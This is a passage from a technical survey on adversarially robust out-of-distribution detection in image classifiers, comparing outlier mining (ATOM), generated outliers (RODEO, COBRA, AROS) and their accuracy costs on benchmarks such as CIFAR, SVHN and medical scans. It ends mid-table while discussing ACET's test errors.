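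One possible reason is that the attack turns easy outliers into useful ones, so that robustness depends less on the starting images than clean detection does. The clean FPR fits this explanation, since it rises steadily from q = 0.125 onwards. Another is that the results may vary a lot between training runs. Each setting had only one run, and the attacked FPR on the held-out images was 5.4%, 19.3% and 9.8% for q = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A gradual change in difficulty would not produce that pattern. A ten-point gap between two settings on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence. The SVHN results are much stronger evidence, because the attacked FPR rises at every step, by almost 60 points in total.

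### What the theory proves

Chen and colleagues also analyse mining in a simplified model. In-distribution points come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. When d is large, nearly all of them lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from μ. The detector accepts a point x if it lies inside a ball, $\|x-u\|_2\le r$, so training has to find the centre u and radius r.

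The OOD distribution can be anything that puts at most a small probability $\epsilon_\tau$ within the distance

$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt{d}+\sigma\gamma+\epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

of μ. Here γ sets the margin between familiar and unfamiliar points, and ε is the attacker's L-infinity budget. Changing every coordinate by ε moves a point by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A ball centred on μ with radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}+\sigma\gamma$ therefore keeps out every attacked point that started farther away than τ, and it rejects at most a fraction $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ of in-distribution points, for some constant c.

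The hard part is estimating $\mu$. The average of $n$ in-distribution points is off by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, and the detector still works if the error is no more than about $\sigma\gamma$, so $n$ must be of order $d/\gamma^2$.

Outliers can replace some of those points. Suppose the outliers lie on a sphere around μ, just outside the in-distribution points. A smaller in-distribution sample, of order $d/\gamma^4$, locates μ to within about $\sigma\gamma^2$, which is too rough for the detector but good enough to start a search. If the candidate centre is off to one side of μ, outliers on that side are too close to it. Moving the centre until no attacked outlier falls within a set distance brings it near μ.

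In the model, a more realistic collection has a share ν of its points on the useful sphere, another share ν in-distribution, and the rest far away. The distant points don't help distinguish a good centre from a bad one, since they are far from both. The in-distribution points do harm because they lie close to the correct centre and count as evidence against it. Mining removes both groups by keeping only the outliers whose distance from the rough centre falls in an interval [a, b]. The model therefore gives a reason for ATOM's practice of dropping both ends of its sorted list, the hardest outliers as well as the easiest.

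Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, this procedure rejects at most a fraction $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ of in-distribution points and accepts at most $\epsilon_\tau$ of attacked OOD points, provided that

$$n\ge\frac{Cd}{\gamma^4}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n'\ge\frac{e^{C\gamma^4}}{\nu^2\eta^2}\log\frac{d\sigma}{\alpha}$$

Here n′ is the size of the outlier collection, C is a sufficiently large constant, and η measures how evenly the useful outliers cover their sphere. The proposition also assumes that the sphere is neither too close to the in-distribution points nor too far from them, that the easy outliers are much farther out, and that the attack is small enough. It guarantees that suitable values of a, b and the other settings exist, and the values chosen in the proof depend on the true radius of the sphere.

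The required number of labelled examples, $n$, falls by a factor of $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ is of order $d^{1/8}$, $n$ falls from order $d^{3/4}$ to order $d^{1/2}$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has $d = 3{,}072$ values, that is a drop from about 413 to about 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The second condition is much harder to meet. With the same γ, $\gamma^4$ equals $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55, and even with C = 1 the guarantee requires more than $10^{24}$ outliers, while Tiny Images has about $8\times10^7$. Chen and colleagues also give a milder bound, but it assumes that the outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly, and no collection of web photographs surrounds a class that evenly. Under that assumption, averaging the selected outliers finds the centre, and n′ only has to be of order $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$.

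The proposition also allows only very small attacks. It requires $\sigma^2\gamma^2\ge C\epsilon\sigma_o d$, where $\sigma_o$ is slightly larger than σ and sets the radius of the sphere. For d = 3,072 and the same γ, ε must be less than 0.0024σ. If pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, this limits ε to about 0.0006, roughly one fiftieth of the 8/255 used in the experiments.

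The model offers an explanation of how mining can help, but it can't predict how much mining helps on images, because real classes do not form a ball and ATOM ranks outliers by a changing network's scores instead of by distance from a fixed centre. The experiments also did not test the model's main prediction, that mining reduces the number of in-distribution examples needed, because they always used the full training sets.

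### How much the collection matters

On CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images, ATOM accepts 20.55% of attacked OOD images and ACET accepts 74.45%. This 53.9-point gap is the paper's main result. In the ablation, training with ATOM's objective on randomly selected outliers gives 44.31%, so about 30 points of the gap come from the reject class and other differences in training, and about 24 come from mining. Chen and colleagues applied the half-batch rule to ACET too, so it is not one of those differences.

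They then repeated the comparison with a different outlier set, made by adding a small border to each image in a 64-by-64 version of ImageNet and taking a random 32-by-32 crop. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, but the team expects most crops to miss the object. The table gives the FPR under attack.

| In-distribution set | Method | Tiny Images | Cropped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
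| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 99.94% | 91.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 74.45% | 17.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 20.55% | 7.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 100.00% | 96.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 76.27% | 26.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 38.72% | 18.32% |
| SVHN | Outlier exposure | 69.36% | 68.76% |
| SVHN | ACET | 29.33% | 2.37% |
| SVHN | ATOM | 7.02% | 0.14% |

With the new outliers, ATOM's lead over ACET shrinks from 53.9 points to 9.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6 to 7.9 on CIFAR-100, so about four fifths of the gap depended on the choice of outlier collection. On both datasets, ACET with cropped ImageNet is more robust than ATOM with Tiny Images, even though ACET doesn't mine outliers or use a reject class. Plain outlier exposure still fails with the new outliers, so training still needs the attack even with a better collection.

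One likely reason is that cropped ImageNet has little contamination. With these crops, q = 0 was best for all three datasets, which suggests that the hardest crops are mostly genuine outliers. ACET has no way to skip mislabelled outliers, so it should gain the most from a collection that has few of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because ACET also improved by 27 points on SVHN, where contamination was never a problem. The crops may also show larger and sharper textures than whole photographs shrunk to the same size, so they may resemble some of the test images more closely.

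The new outliers worsened results on clean CIFAR-10 tests, where the FPR of outlier exposure rose from 3.66% to 9.70% and ATOM's rose from 1.69% to 4.08%. On CIFAR-100, clean results improved for both methods, and ATOM's FPR fell from 32.30% to 15.49%.

The choice of network also affects the comparison. The results above come from DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. With a WideResNet and Tiny Images, ACET accepted 40.22% of attacked OOD images on CIFAR-10 and ATOM accepted 33.66%, a gap of less than seven points. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 51 points. Because ACET's training is unstable, one run per setting isn't enough to tell whether ACET is a worse method or had an unlucky run. ATOM beat ACET in all nine combinations of dataset, collection and network that Chen and colleagues report, so it is fairly safe to conclude that ATOM does better,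 but not by how much.

*HALO* later retrained ATOM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and TIN597, an outlier set from the OpenOOD benchmark, and reported much lower scores. When an attack with a budget of 8/255 targeted only the OOD images, ATOM's AUROC averaged about 65% over six test sets and was 49.8%, no better than chance, on CIFAR-100. The 88.9% in the original paper came from a different network, outlier collection and group of test sets, so the drop can't be attributed to the new outliers alone.

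### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer in good conscience repeat many of these experiments with the original data. In June 2020, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) criticised how researchers had assembled such collections, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in response. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the collection had racist and sexist labels, including a racial slur on nearly 2,000 images, as well as pornographic pictures taken without consent. Its creators, at MIT and New York University, apologised and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

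In a statement printed by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed the automated collection procedure, which took its search terms from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. Some of those nouns were derogatory. The creators did not try to repair the collection because it was too large to check by hand and people often can't recognise what a 32-by-32 image shows. Near-duplicates of the CIFAR classes had also remained in the collection because it was so large and people had checked little of it.

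Copies still circulate. The documentation of a software library for OOD detection, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, links to one.

The closest replacement is a cleaned subset of 300,000 images, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer for download in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images from CIFAR classes, images with divisive metadata, and images from Places and LSUN classes. The last step matters for evaluation because Places and LSUN are common OOD test sets, and a detector trained on the same kinds of scenes has an easier test.

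For plain outlier exposure, the subset seems to work about as well as the full collection. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) used the subset to train DenseNets and measured a clean FPR of 3.95% on CIFAR-10 and 47.04% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues had measured 3.66% and 49.21% with the full collection, though possibly on different test sets.

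Mining is less useful on the subset. ATOM scores 400,000 new candidates per epoch, or 40 million draws over 100 epochs, and the whole subset is smaller than one epoch's sample. With n = 100,000, a method could choose the hardest third of the same images each epoch, instead of the hardest quarter of a new sample. However, the subset should have far fewer mislabelled outliers, so there is less reason to skip the hardest ones.

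Other papers used larger collections. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* trained on almost nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K. The choice of collection can change a method's FPR under attack by more than 50 points, so robustness results from papers that used different collections are not comparable.

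### Selection methods since ATOM

Some later methods use mining to reduce the amount of outlier data needed. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a 2020 method by Li and Vasconcelos that keeps the training objective of outlier exposure but resamples the outlier collection to favour hard examples. Networks trained on the smaller set detect OOD inputs about as well as those trained on the full collection.

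*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) selects outliers for long-tailed training sets, in which a few "head" classes have many images and the "tail" classes have very few. Its score measures whether the network would assign an outlier to a head class, a tail class or neither, and the method selects about equal numbers of each kind. ATOM uses a single ranking without this balance, so if a network often confuses outliers with one group of classes, the hardest part of the ranking may consist mostly of those outliers.

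Other work addresses the in-distribution images that ATOM tries to skip. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two earlier methods, UDG and ETOOD, which cluster unlabelled images to pick out the in-distribution ones. Clustering can in principle separate a leftover in-distribution image, such as a cat, from a genuine outlier that looks hard, which a fixed q cannot. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers* treats outliers as a noisy source of in-distribution data, since many of them share attributes with the training classes. Wan, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *AOE*, recalibrate the outliers' labels instead of selecting among the outliers.

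The 2026 subspace paper tested an outlier collection that closely resembles the training data, with 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution set and 800 others as outliers. Its method, RecOE, had a lower clean FPR than plain outlier exposure (63.57% against 69.17%) but also a lower AUROC (80.78% against 85.78%). Both FPRs are high, even though the outliers came from the same source as the labelled images and should have included many hard ones.

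These methods all build on outlier exposure without an inner attack, so their gains may not carry over to attacked inputs. In the ATOM ablation, mining alone improved clean detection considerably but left the attacked FPR at almost 100%. HALO attacks its outliers but has no mining step.

A selection rule can only choose from the outliers already in the collection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure did not improve detection of MNIST digits, probably because they look so unlike natural photographs. *RODEO* reports a similar weakness in ALOE, ATOM and ATD, which perform worse when the in-distribution images are far from their fixed outlier set. For a classifier of medical scans, for example, every web photograph would probably be an easy outlier, and even the hardest 100,000 would be far from anything a scanner produces. One way around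 this is to make synthetic outliers from the training images.

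## Generating outliers when no suitable collection exists

Web photographs can be very poor outliers for brain scans. In *RODEO*, a detector trained on normal brain MRI scans, with ImageNet photographs as outliers, had an AUROC of 69.3% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. A network can tell a grey scan from a photograph of a beach without learning what a normal scan looks like. An abnormal scan then falls on the normal side of the boundary, or so close to it that a small perturbation is enough to change how it ranks against normal scans.

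Better collections are hard to get. Real anomalies are scarce in medical imaging, as Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. In MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection benchmark of photographed products and materials, the OOD inputs are the same items with scratches, cracks or dirt, which few web photographs show.

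### A single normal class

Both tasks are usually novelty detection problems, in which the training images all belong to one class, called normal, and the detector has to flag everything else. Methods that learn features by telling labelled classes apart don't work in this setting. The uniform target fails too, because a softmax over one class always gives that class a probability of 1, so training can't lower the network's confidence. A reject class or a discriminator still works, but only with outliers to train on.

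The quality of the generated outliers and the training objective both matter, so generating outliers and attacking them isn't sufficient. *PatchGuard* (2025) adapted existing anomaly detectors, including some that generate anomalous images, to adversarial training and found that they remained vulnerable.

### How RODEO makes an outlier

RODEO starts from a normal image and the name of its class, and uses three pretrained models. Word2Vec represents words as vectors. CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, where a picture lies close to a description that fits it. GLIDE is a diffusion model, a network that produces images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The procedure is as follows:

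1. Find the 1,000 words closest to the class name in Word2Vec. For "screw", one of them is "nail".
2. Remove words that CLIP places too close to the class name. The threshold is the average distance between two ImageNet class names.
3. Add fourteen phrases that describe damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw". These cover OOD inputs that show the right object in the wrong condition.
4. Add noise to a normal image, stopping at a random point between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
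5. Remove the noise with GLIDE while steering the image towards one of the labels.
6. Discard the result if CLIP finds it too similar to the original class name. The threshold is the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and wrong class names.

In step 5, GLIDE predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ for the slightly less noisy image. RODEO shifts the mean in the direction that makes the image fit the label c better:

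$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\Bigl(\mu_t+s\,\Sigma_t\nabla_{x_t}\bigl[E_I(x_t)\cdot E_T(c)\bigr],\;\Sigma_t\Bigr)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. Starting from a partly noised scan preserves much of the scan's style. The starting noise level is random, which adds variety because more noise allows larger changes.

The filter in step 6 seems to work against the damage phrases in step 3. A picture of a broken screw still shows a screw, so it should fit the word "screw" better than an average photograph fits a wrong label. The paper's example outliers include damaged products, so some evidently pass, but the filter may remove many of the most useful images.

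RODEO makes one outlier per normal image, or up to 3,000 in total if there are fewer than about 100 normal images. Like ATOM, it then trains a classifier with K+1 outputs, where K is the number of normal classes, so a single normal class gives two outputs. Unlike ATOM, it attacks both the normal images and the outliers during training, using ten-step PGD.

### Clean and attacked scores

The table gives AUROC for novelty detection. For datasets with several classes, each class serves as the normal class in turn, and the table gives the average AUROC. PGD attacks both normal and OOD test images with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. The maximum perturbation is 8/255 for the first five datasets and 2/255 for the other six, which have larger images. The last two columns give results for the same training with ImageNet photographs as outliers.

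| Normal data | RODEO, clean | RODEO, attacked | ImageNet outliers, clean | ImageNet outliers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 70.2% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 62.1% | 79.6% | 64.5% |
| MNIST | 99.4% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 42.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.6% | 87.2% | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| SVHN | 78.6% | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
| MVTec-AD | 61.5% | 14.9% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
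| Head CT | 87.3% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| Brain MRI | 76.3% | 68.4% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Brain tumour scans | 89.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% | 22.1% |
| Covid-19 chest images | 79.6% | 58.3% | 62.7% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet-30 | 86.1% | 73.5% | not tested | not tested |

Generated outliers help most where web photographs are least suitable. On the four medical datasets, they raise AUROC under attack by 35 to 68 points. On the CIFAR datasets, they don't clearly help, because ImageNet already contains many images that resemble the normal class.

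Industrial inspection remains unsolved. RODEO's AUROC of 14.9% on MVTec-AD means that the attack usually makes damaged products look more normal than intact ones. An earlier robust method, PrincipaLS, scored 24.0% on the same dataset, although it averaged 31.7% over all eleven datasets, against RODEO's 63.5%. RODEO is also weak on clean MVTec-AD images, where PatchCore, which has no defence against attacks, scored 99.6%.

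Stronger attacks hardly changed the results. RODEO averaged 63.8% under AutoAttack and 62.6% under Adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that adjusts its starting points and effort to the model. Training on the same generated outliers without attacks during training gave 0.0% under PGD on all six datasets tested.

RODEO's advantage is smaller when there are many labelled classes of ordinary photographs. With all of CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, RODEO averaged 69.5% under attack over nine OOD test sets, and ATD averaged 69.1%. With CIFAR-100, RODEO averaged 64.7% and ATD 54.8%.

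### Diverse, near and distinguishable

*RODEO* claims that outliers must be diverse, near the normal data, and still distinguishable from it. A simple model supports the first two properties. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, test-time OOD inputs follow one centred on 4, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the normal inputs and the training outliers. If the outliers are centred on 4, the boundary is at 2 and the error under attack is 6.7%. If they are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the error rises to 15.7%, because more attacked OOD inputs are classified as normal.

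The theorem applies only to outliers at least as far from the normal data as the test inputs are. Outliers centred on 2 put the boundary at 1, and the error is again 15.7% because the detector rejects many normal inputs. In this model, outliers therefore work best when they are about as close to the normal data as the OOD inputs the detector will encounter, not as close as possible.

In the model, if the outliers used for training lack diversity and form a single cluster, the best boundary is a flat plane. This boundary accepts all of a test cluster on the opposite side of the normal data, so the error is 50%. If the training outliers surround the normal data evenly, the best boundary is a sphere, and the error falls to zero for very tight clusters.

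The experiments give less clear evidence that outliers help more when they are near the training data. Replacing Tiny ImageNet with SVHN, MNIST or noise as the outlier set made ALOE and ATD much worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. These replacements are both farther from CIFAR-10 and less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two properties. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also found that generated near outliers improve detection, though only on clean inputs.

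A second experiment kept RODEO's training but changed the source of the outliers. The scores are averages over CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, MVTec-AD, head CT and Covid-19 images.

| Source of outliers | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54.8% | 7.1% |
| FITYMI: diffusion model of the normal data, with training stopped early | 56.3% | 20.6% |
| Dream-OOD: Stable Diffusion, sampled in an embedding space | 62.4% | 22.7% |
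| Mixup: ImageNet photographs blended with normal images | 62.6% | 25.3% |
| GOE: pretrained GAN | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| RODEO | 85.1% | 65.6% |

The paper also scores each source with a measure that combines nearness and diversity. RODEO scores highest on all six datasets, but the measure doesn't predict the other results well. On CIFAR-10, Mixup scores slightly higher than plain ImageNet photographs (3.34 against 3.21), but its AUROC under attack is only 30.8%, compared with 69.3% for the photographs. The third property may explain the gap. A blend of a normal image and a photograph still contains the normal object, so training the network to reject the blend conflicts with training it to accept the original. The same conflict could explain why FITYMI's clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 is only 29.5%, since its images are designed to resemble the normal class.

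### COBRA: distortions instead of captions

COBRA, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, needs only the normal images. It makes each outlier by applying at least two severe distortions in random order, such as cutting the image into shuffled tiles, rotating it, blurring it heavily or pasting one part over another. Some distorted images still look normal, so COBRA tests each result:

1. Before the main training, train a classifier to recognise which distortion someone applied to an image. The distortions supply the labels.
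2. Use this classifier to turn the undistorted normal images into features, and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them.
3. Accept a distorted image as an outlier only if its likelihood is lower than that of 95% of normal images. Otherwise, distort the image again.

During its main training, COBRA attacks both the normal images and the outliers made by distorting them. It uses a contrastive loss, which draws slightly altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart. Because this loss also pushes normal images away from one another, it can narrow the gap between normal images and outliers. COBRA therefore adds a term that separates each normal image from its own distorted version. Mirzaei and colleagues report a 26.1% improvement in detection under attack over earlier methods, without extra datasets or pretrained models.

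### AROS: outliers in feature space

Like ATD's generator, AROS generates features instead of images, but it draws them from a fitted distribution. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) describe it in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. They first adversarially train a classifier on the labelled images and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor. They then fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, sample from it and keep only the unlikely samples as outliers. AROS never attacks these outliers, so it is an alternative to adversarial outlier exposure rather than an example of it.

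The next layer, a neural ordinary differential equation, is meant to provide the robustness. It takes the features as the starting position of a moving point z and learns a rule for the point's motion, $dz/dt=h(z)$. The motion stops where $h(z)=0$, so such a point is called an equilibrium. Small deviations from a stable equilibrium shrink over time. In one dimension, if h has a slope of −1, a deviation shrinks to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of its original size over the five time units that AROS uses.

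With J for the matrix of derivatives of h, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+\gamma_1\|h(z)\|_2+\gamma_2\exp\Bigl(\sum_i J_{ii}\Bigr)+\gamma_3\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\bigl(-|J_{ii}|+\sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The first term trains the final layer to separate in-distribution features from generated ones. The second makes the features lie near equilibria. The last two make each diagonal entry of J negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined, which is a sufficient condition for stability. (The paper prints a minus sign before the first sum, which would reward positive entries. The formula here uses the sign that matches the paper's explanation.) A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the equilibria of the two groups apart.

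This doesn't guarantee robustness to attacked images. The theory covers only small deviations from an equilibrium, and the loss encourages stability at the training features but doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. If an attack moves an OOD image's features close to a familiar equilibrium, the same dynamics pull them even closer to it.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images through the whole detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

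| In-distribution / OOD | AROS, clean | AROS, PGD (1,000 steps) | AROS, AutoAttack | AROS, Adaptive AutoAttack | RODEO, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 93.0% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet / textures | 78.3% | 69.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 19.4% |
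| ImageNet / iNaturalist | 84.6% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 70.5% | 15.0% |

The generated outliers contribute little to these scores. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, replacing them with Gaussian noise in feature space lowers AUROC under PGD from 80.1% to 76.5%. Replacing the stability loss with plain cross-entropy lowers it to 17.6%.

Another ablation raises doubts about whether the attack was strong enough. With an ordinary feature extractor, AROS still scores 56.7% under attack, whereas ATD with such an extractor scored 2.9% on its own test sets. A stable later layer shouldn't help much, since it can't separate inputs whose features already match. PGD may therefore have missed effective perturbations. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, found only slightly more, which counts against this explanation. An attack aimed directly at the extractor's features would be a better test. Until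 someone runs one, AROS's attacked scores are best treated as upper limits.

For CIFAR-100 against LSUN and iSUN, Mirzaei and Mathis also list lower attacked scores for RODEO than the *RODEO* paper does. They give 63.1% and 65.6%, just below the 68.1% and 67.9% of AROS, while the *RODEO* paper gives 83.1% and 75.6%. The clean scores are identical and the attacked scores differ by exactly 20 and 10 points, so these look like copying errors. With the original figures, RODEO scores higher than AROS on both sets. AROS's lead on near OOD inputs is much larger and doesn't depend on these entries.

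### Perturbing outliers to shape the energy

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) use an attack mainly to improve clean detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, they replace confidence with the energy score, computed from the logits $z_k$:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

An image with low energy counts as familiar. With ten classes, an image whose logits are all 0 has an energy of −2.3, and an image with one logit at 10 and the rest at 0 has an energy of −10. If two logits are at 10, as for a picture that could be a cat or a dog, confidence falls to 50% but the energy is −10.7, so the image still counts as familiar. The score also has a theoretical motivation, since one can interpret any classifier as a model of the data in which the density at x is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$.

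The outliers are about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the in-distribution data. Botschen and colleagues sample it with twice the usual noise variance to get less realistic images. They then move every pixel value by one step of size ε = 0.5 in the direction that lowers the energy:

$$\hat{x}=x-\epsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x E(x)$$

Finally, they fine-tune a trained classifier for ten epochs with the usual outlier exposure loss on the perturbed images. This loss controls the energy only indirectly. Its outlier term, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, equals −E(x) minus the average logit, so the network can lower it either by raising the energy or by raising the small logits. An outlier with all ten logits at 10 minimizes this term but has an energy of −12.3, low enough to make it look like a very familiar input.

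The method still improves clean detection. These are AUROC scores for the energy detector, averaged over eight OOD test sets, two of which are noise:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| Synthetic outliers, unperturbed | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Synthetic outliers with Gaussian noise | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Synthetic outliers, adversarially perturbed | 96.8% | 93.7% |

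Random noise accounts for nearly all of the gain from perturbation on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of it on CIFAR-100, so the direction of the attack matters mainly on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset.

The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Botschen and colleagues attack only the OOD test images, with a single gradient step. Their detector stays above chance at every perturbation size they try, but Mądry and colleagues found that resistance to single-step attacks may not carry over to PGD. Training with PGD gave worse detection than training with one step, and perturbing the in-distribution images as well made performance significantly worse. Both results are consistent with the perturbation working more as data augmentation than as a defence.

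### Requirements, and outliers that are really normal

The methods differ in what the user must supply:

| Method | Class labels | Class names | Models trained on other data | Safeguard against normal outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RODEO | only with several classes | yes | Word2Vec, CLIP, GLIDE | CLIP thresholds for words and images |
| COBRA | no | no | none | likelihood threshold |
| AROS | yes | no | none | likelihood threshold |
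| Botschen and colleagues | yes | no | none | none |

The need for a class name is easy to meet, since a hospital, for example, knows that its training images are normal head scans. The pretrained models are a greater limitation, because GLIDE and CLIP must be able to represent roughly what a damaged version of the object looks like. AROS avoids this limitation, but it fits each class separately, which helps less when the training data has only one unlabelled class.

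Collected outlier pools contain some normal images, as the near-duplicates in Tiny Images showed, but a generator that starts from normal data can produce large numbers of them. Attacking the outliers makes these mislabelled images more harmful. *FrameShield* (2025), which detects anomalies in video, explains that the attack on a mislabelled normal example exaggerates its normal features. The network then learns to reject an especially typical normal input.

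AROS measures this risk most clearly. By default, it keeps only generated features that are less likely than almost all of the real ones. When Mirzaei and Mathis loosened the threshold to keep everything less likely than the median real feature, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 88.2% to 65.4% on clean inputs and from 80.1% to 53.0% under attack. Thresholds up to the 10th percentile of real-feature likelihood worked about as well as the default. Botschen and colleagues found their method much less sensitive to how closely the generated images resembled the training data, perhaps because even the most realistic ones have visible flaws. *RODEO* doesn't report results without its filters, so their contribution is unknown.

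Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) warn in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* that the best methods based on distorted normal images exploit a geometric bias in the benchmarks. For example, a rotated car is a useful outlier only if normal cars always appear upright. Microscope slides have no natural orientation, so a rotated normal image is still normal.

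## What robustness costs on unattacked inputs

Most images that reach a deployed classifier will probably be unattacked, so a defence that makes the network worse on those images can do more harm than good. Attacking only the outliers during training usually lowers accuracy on clean test images little or not at all. Attacking the in-distribution training images lowers it more, by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to about twelve points, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

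### Accuracy on clean test images

The table compares each of three methods with ordinary training in the same experiments. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the networks and training schedules differ.

| Method | Budget on training images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, method | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | not attacked | 94.4% | 95.2% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
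| ALOE | 1/255 | 94.1% | 93.9% | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| RATIO | L2, 0.25 | 96.2% | 93.5% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| RATIO | L2, 0.5 | 96.2% | 91.1% | 81.5% | 69.2% |

Small differences in accuracy mean little here. With 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about a quarter of a point for an accuracy near 94% and almost half a point for one near 75%. ALOE's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within that range.

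The ALOE ablation separates the two attacks. Chen and colleagues measured clean accuracy for each combination:

| Training images | Outliers | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | none | 99.3% | 94.1% | 75.3% |
| clean | clean | 99.4% | 94.6% | 74.5% |
| attacked | none | 99.2% | 93.0% | 70.6% |
| attacked | clean | 98.8% | 93.4% | 72.6% |
| attacked | attacked | 98.9% | 93.9% | 71.6% |

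Attacking the training images lowers accuracy on every dataset, with or without outliers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 4.7 points without outliers and by 1.9 points with clean ones. Attacking the outliers as well changes accuracy by less than one point, and raises it on two of the three datasets.

The RATIO experiments by Augustin and colleagues show the same pattern at larger budgets. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100. Adding attacked outliers to adversarial training then changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.4 points across four datasets, with two radii tested on each.

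A likely reason is that some fragile features an attacker can reverse are useful on clean images. A texture too weak to survive an attack may help the network tell a leopard from a tiger. Adversarial training discourages the network from using that texture, but when only the outliers are attacked, the classification loss still rewards using it.

The drop in points is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the number of classes can't fully explain this, because ALOE loses only 0.4 points on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. Several CIFAR-100 classes look alike, unlike GTSRB's traffic signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart.

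The datasets look more similar when the loss is measured as a relative increase in error rate instead of in percentage points of accuracy. In the ALOE experiments, adversarial training without outliers raised the error rate from 5.9% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.7% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100, a relative increase of 19% in both cases. With RATIO's larger radius of 0.5, adversarial training multiplied the error rate by 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.6 on CIFAR-100. So accuracy falls by more points on a dataset where the network already makes many mistakes, even when the error rate grows by the same factor or a smaller one.

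### Why ACET lost three points

ACET attacks only outliers, so it should cost little accuracy. In its original form it did. Hein and colleagues measured these test errors:

| Training set | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.52% |
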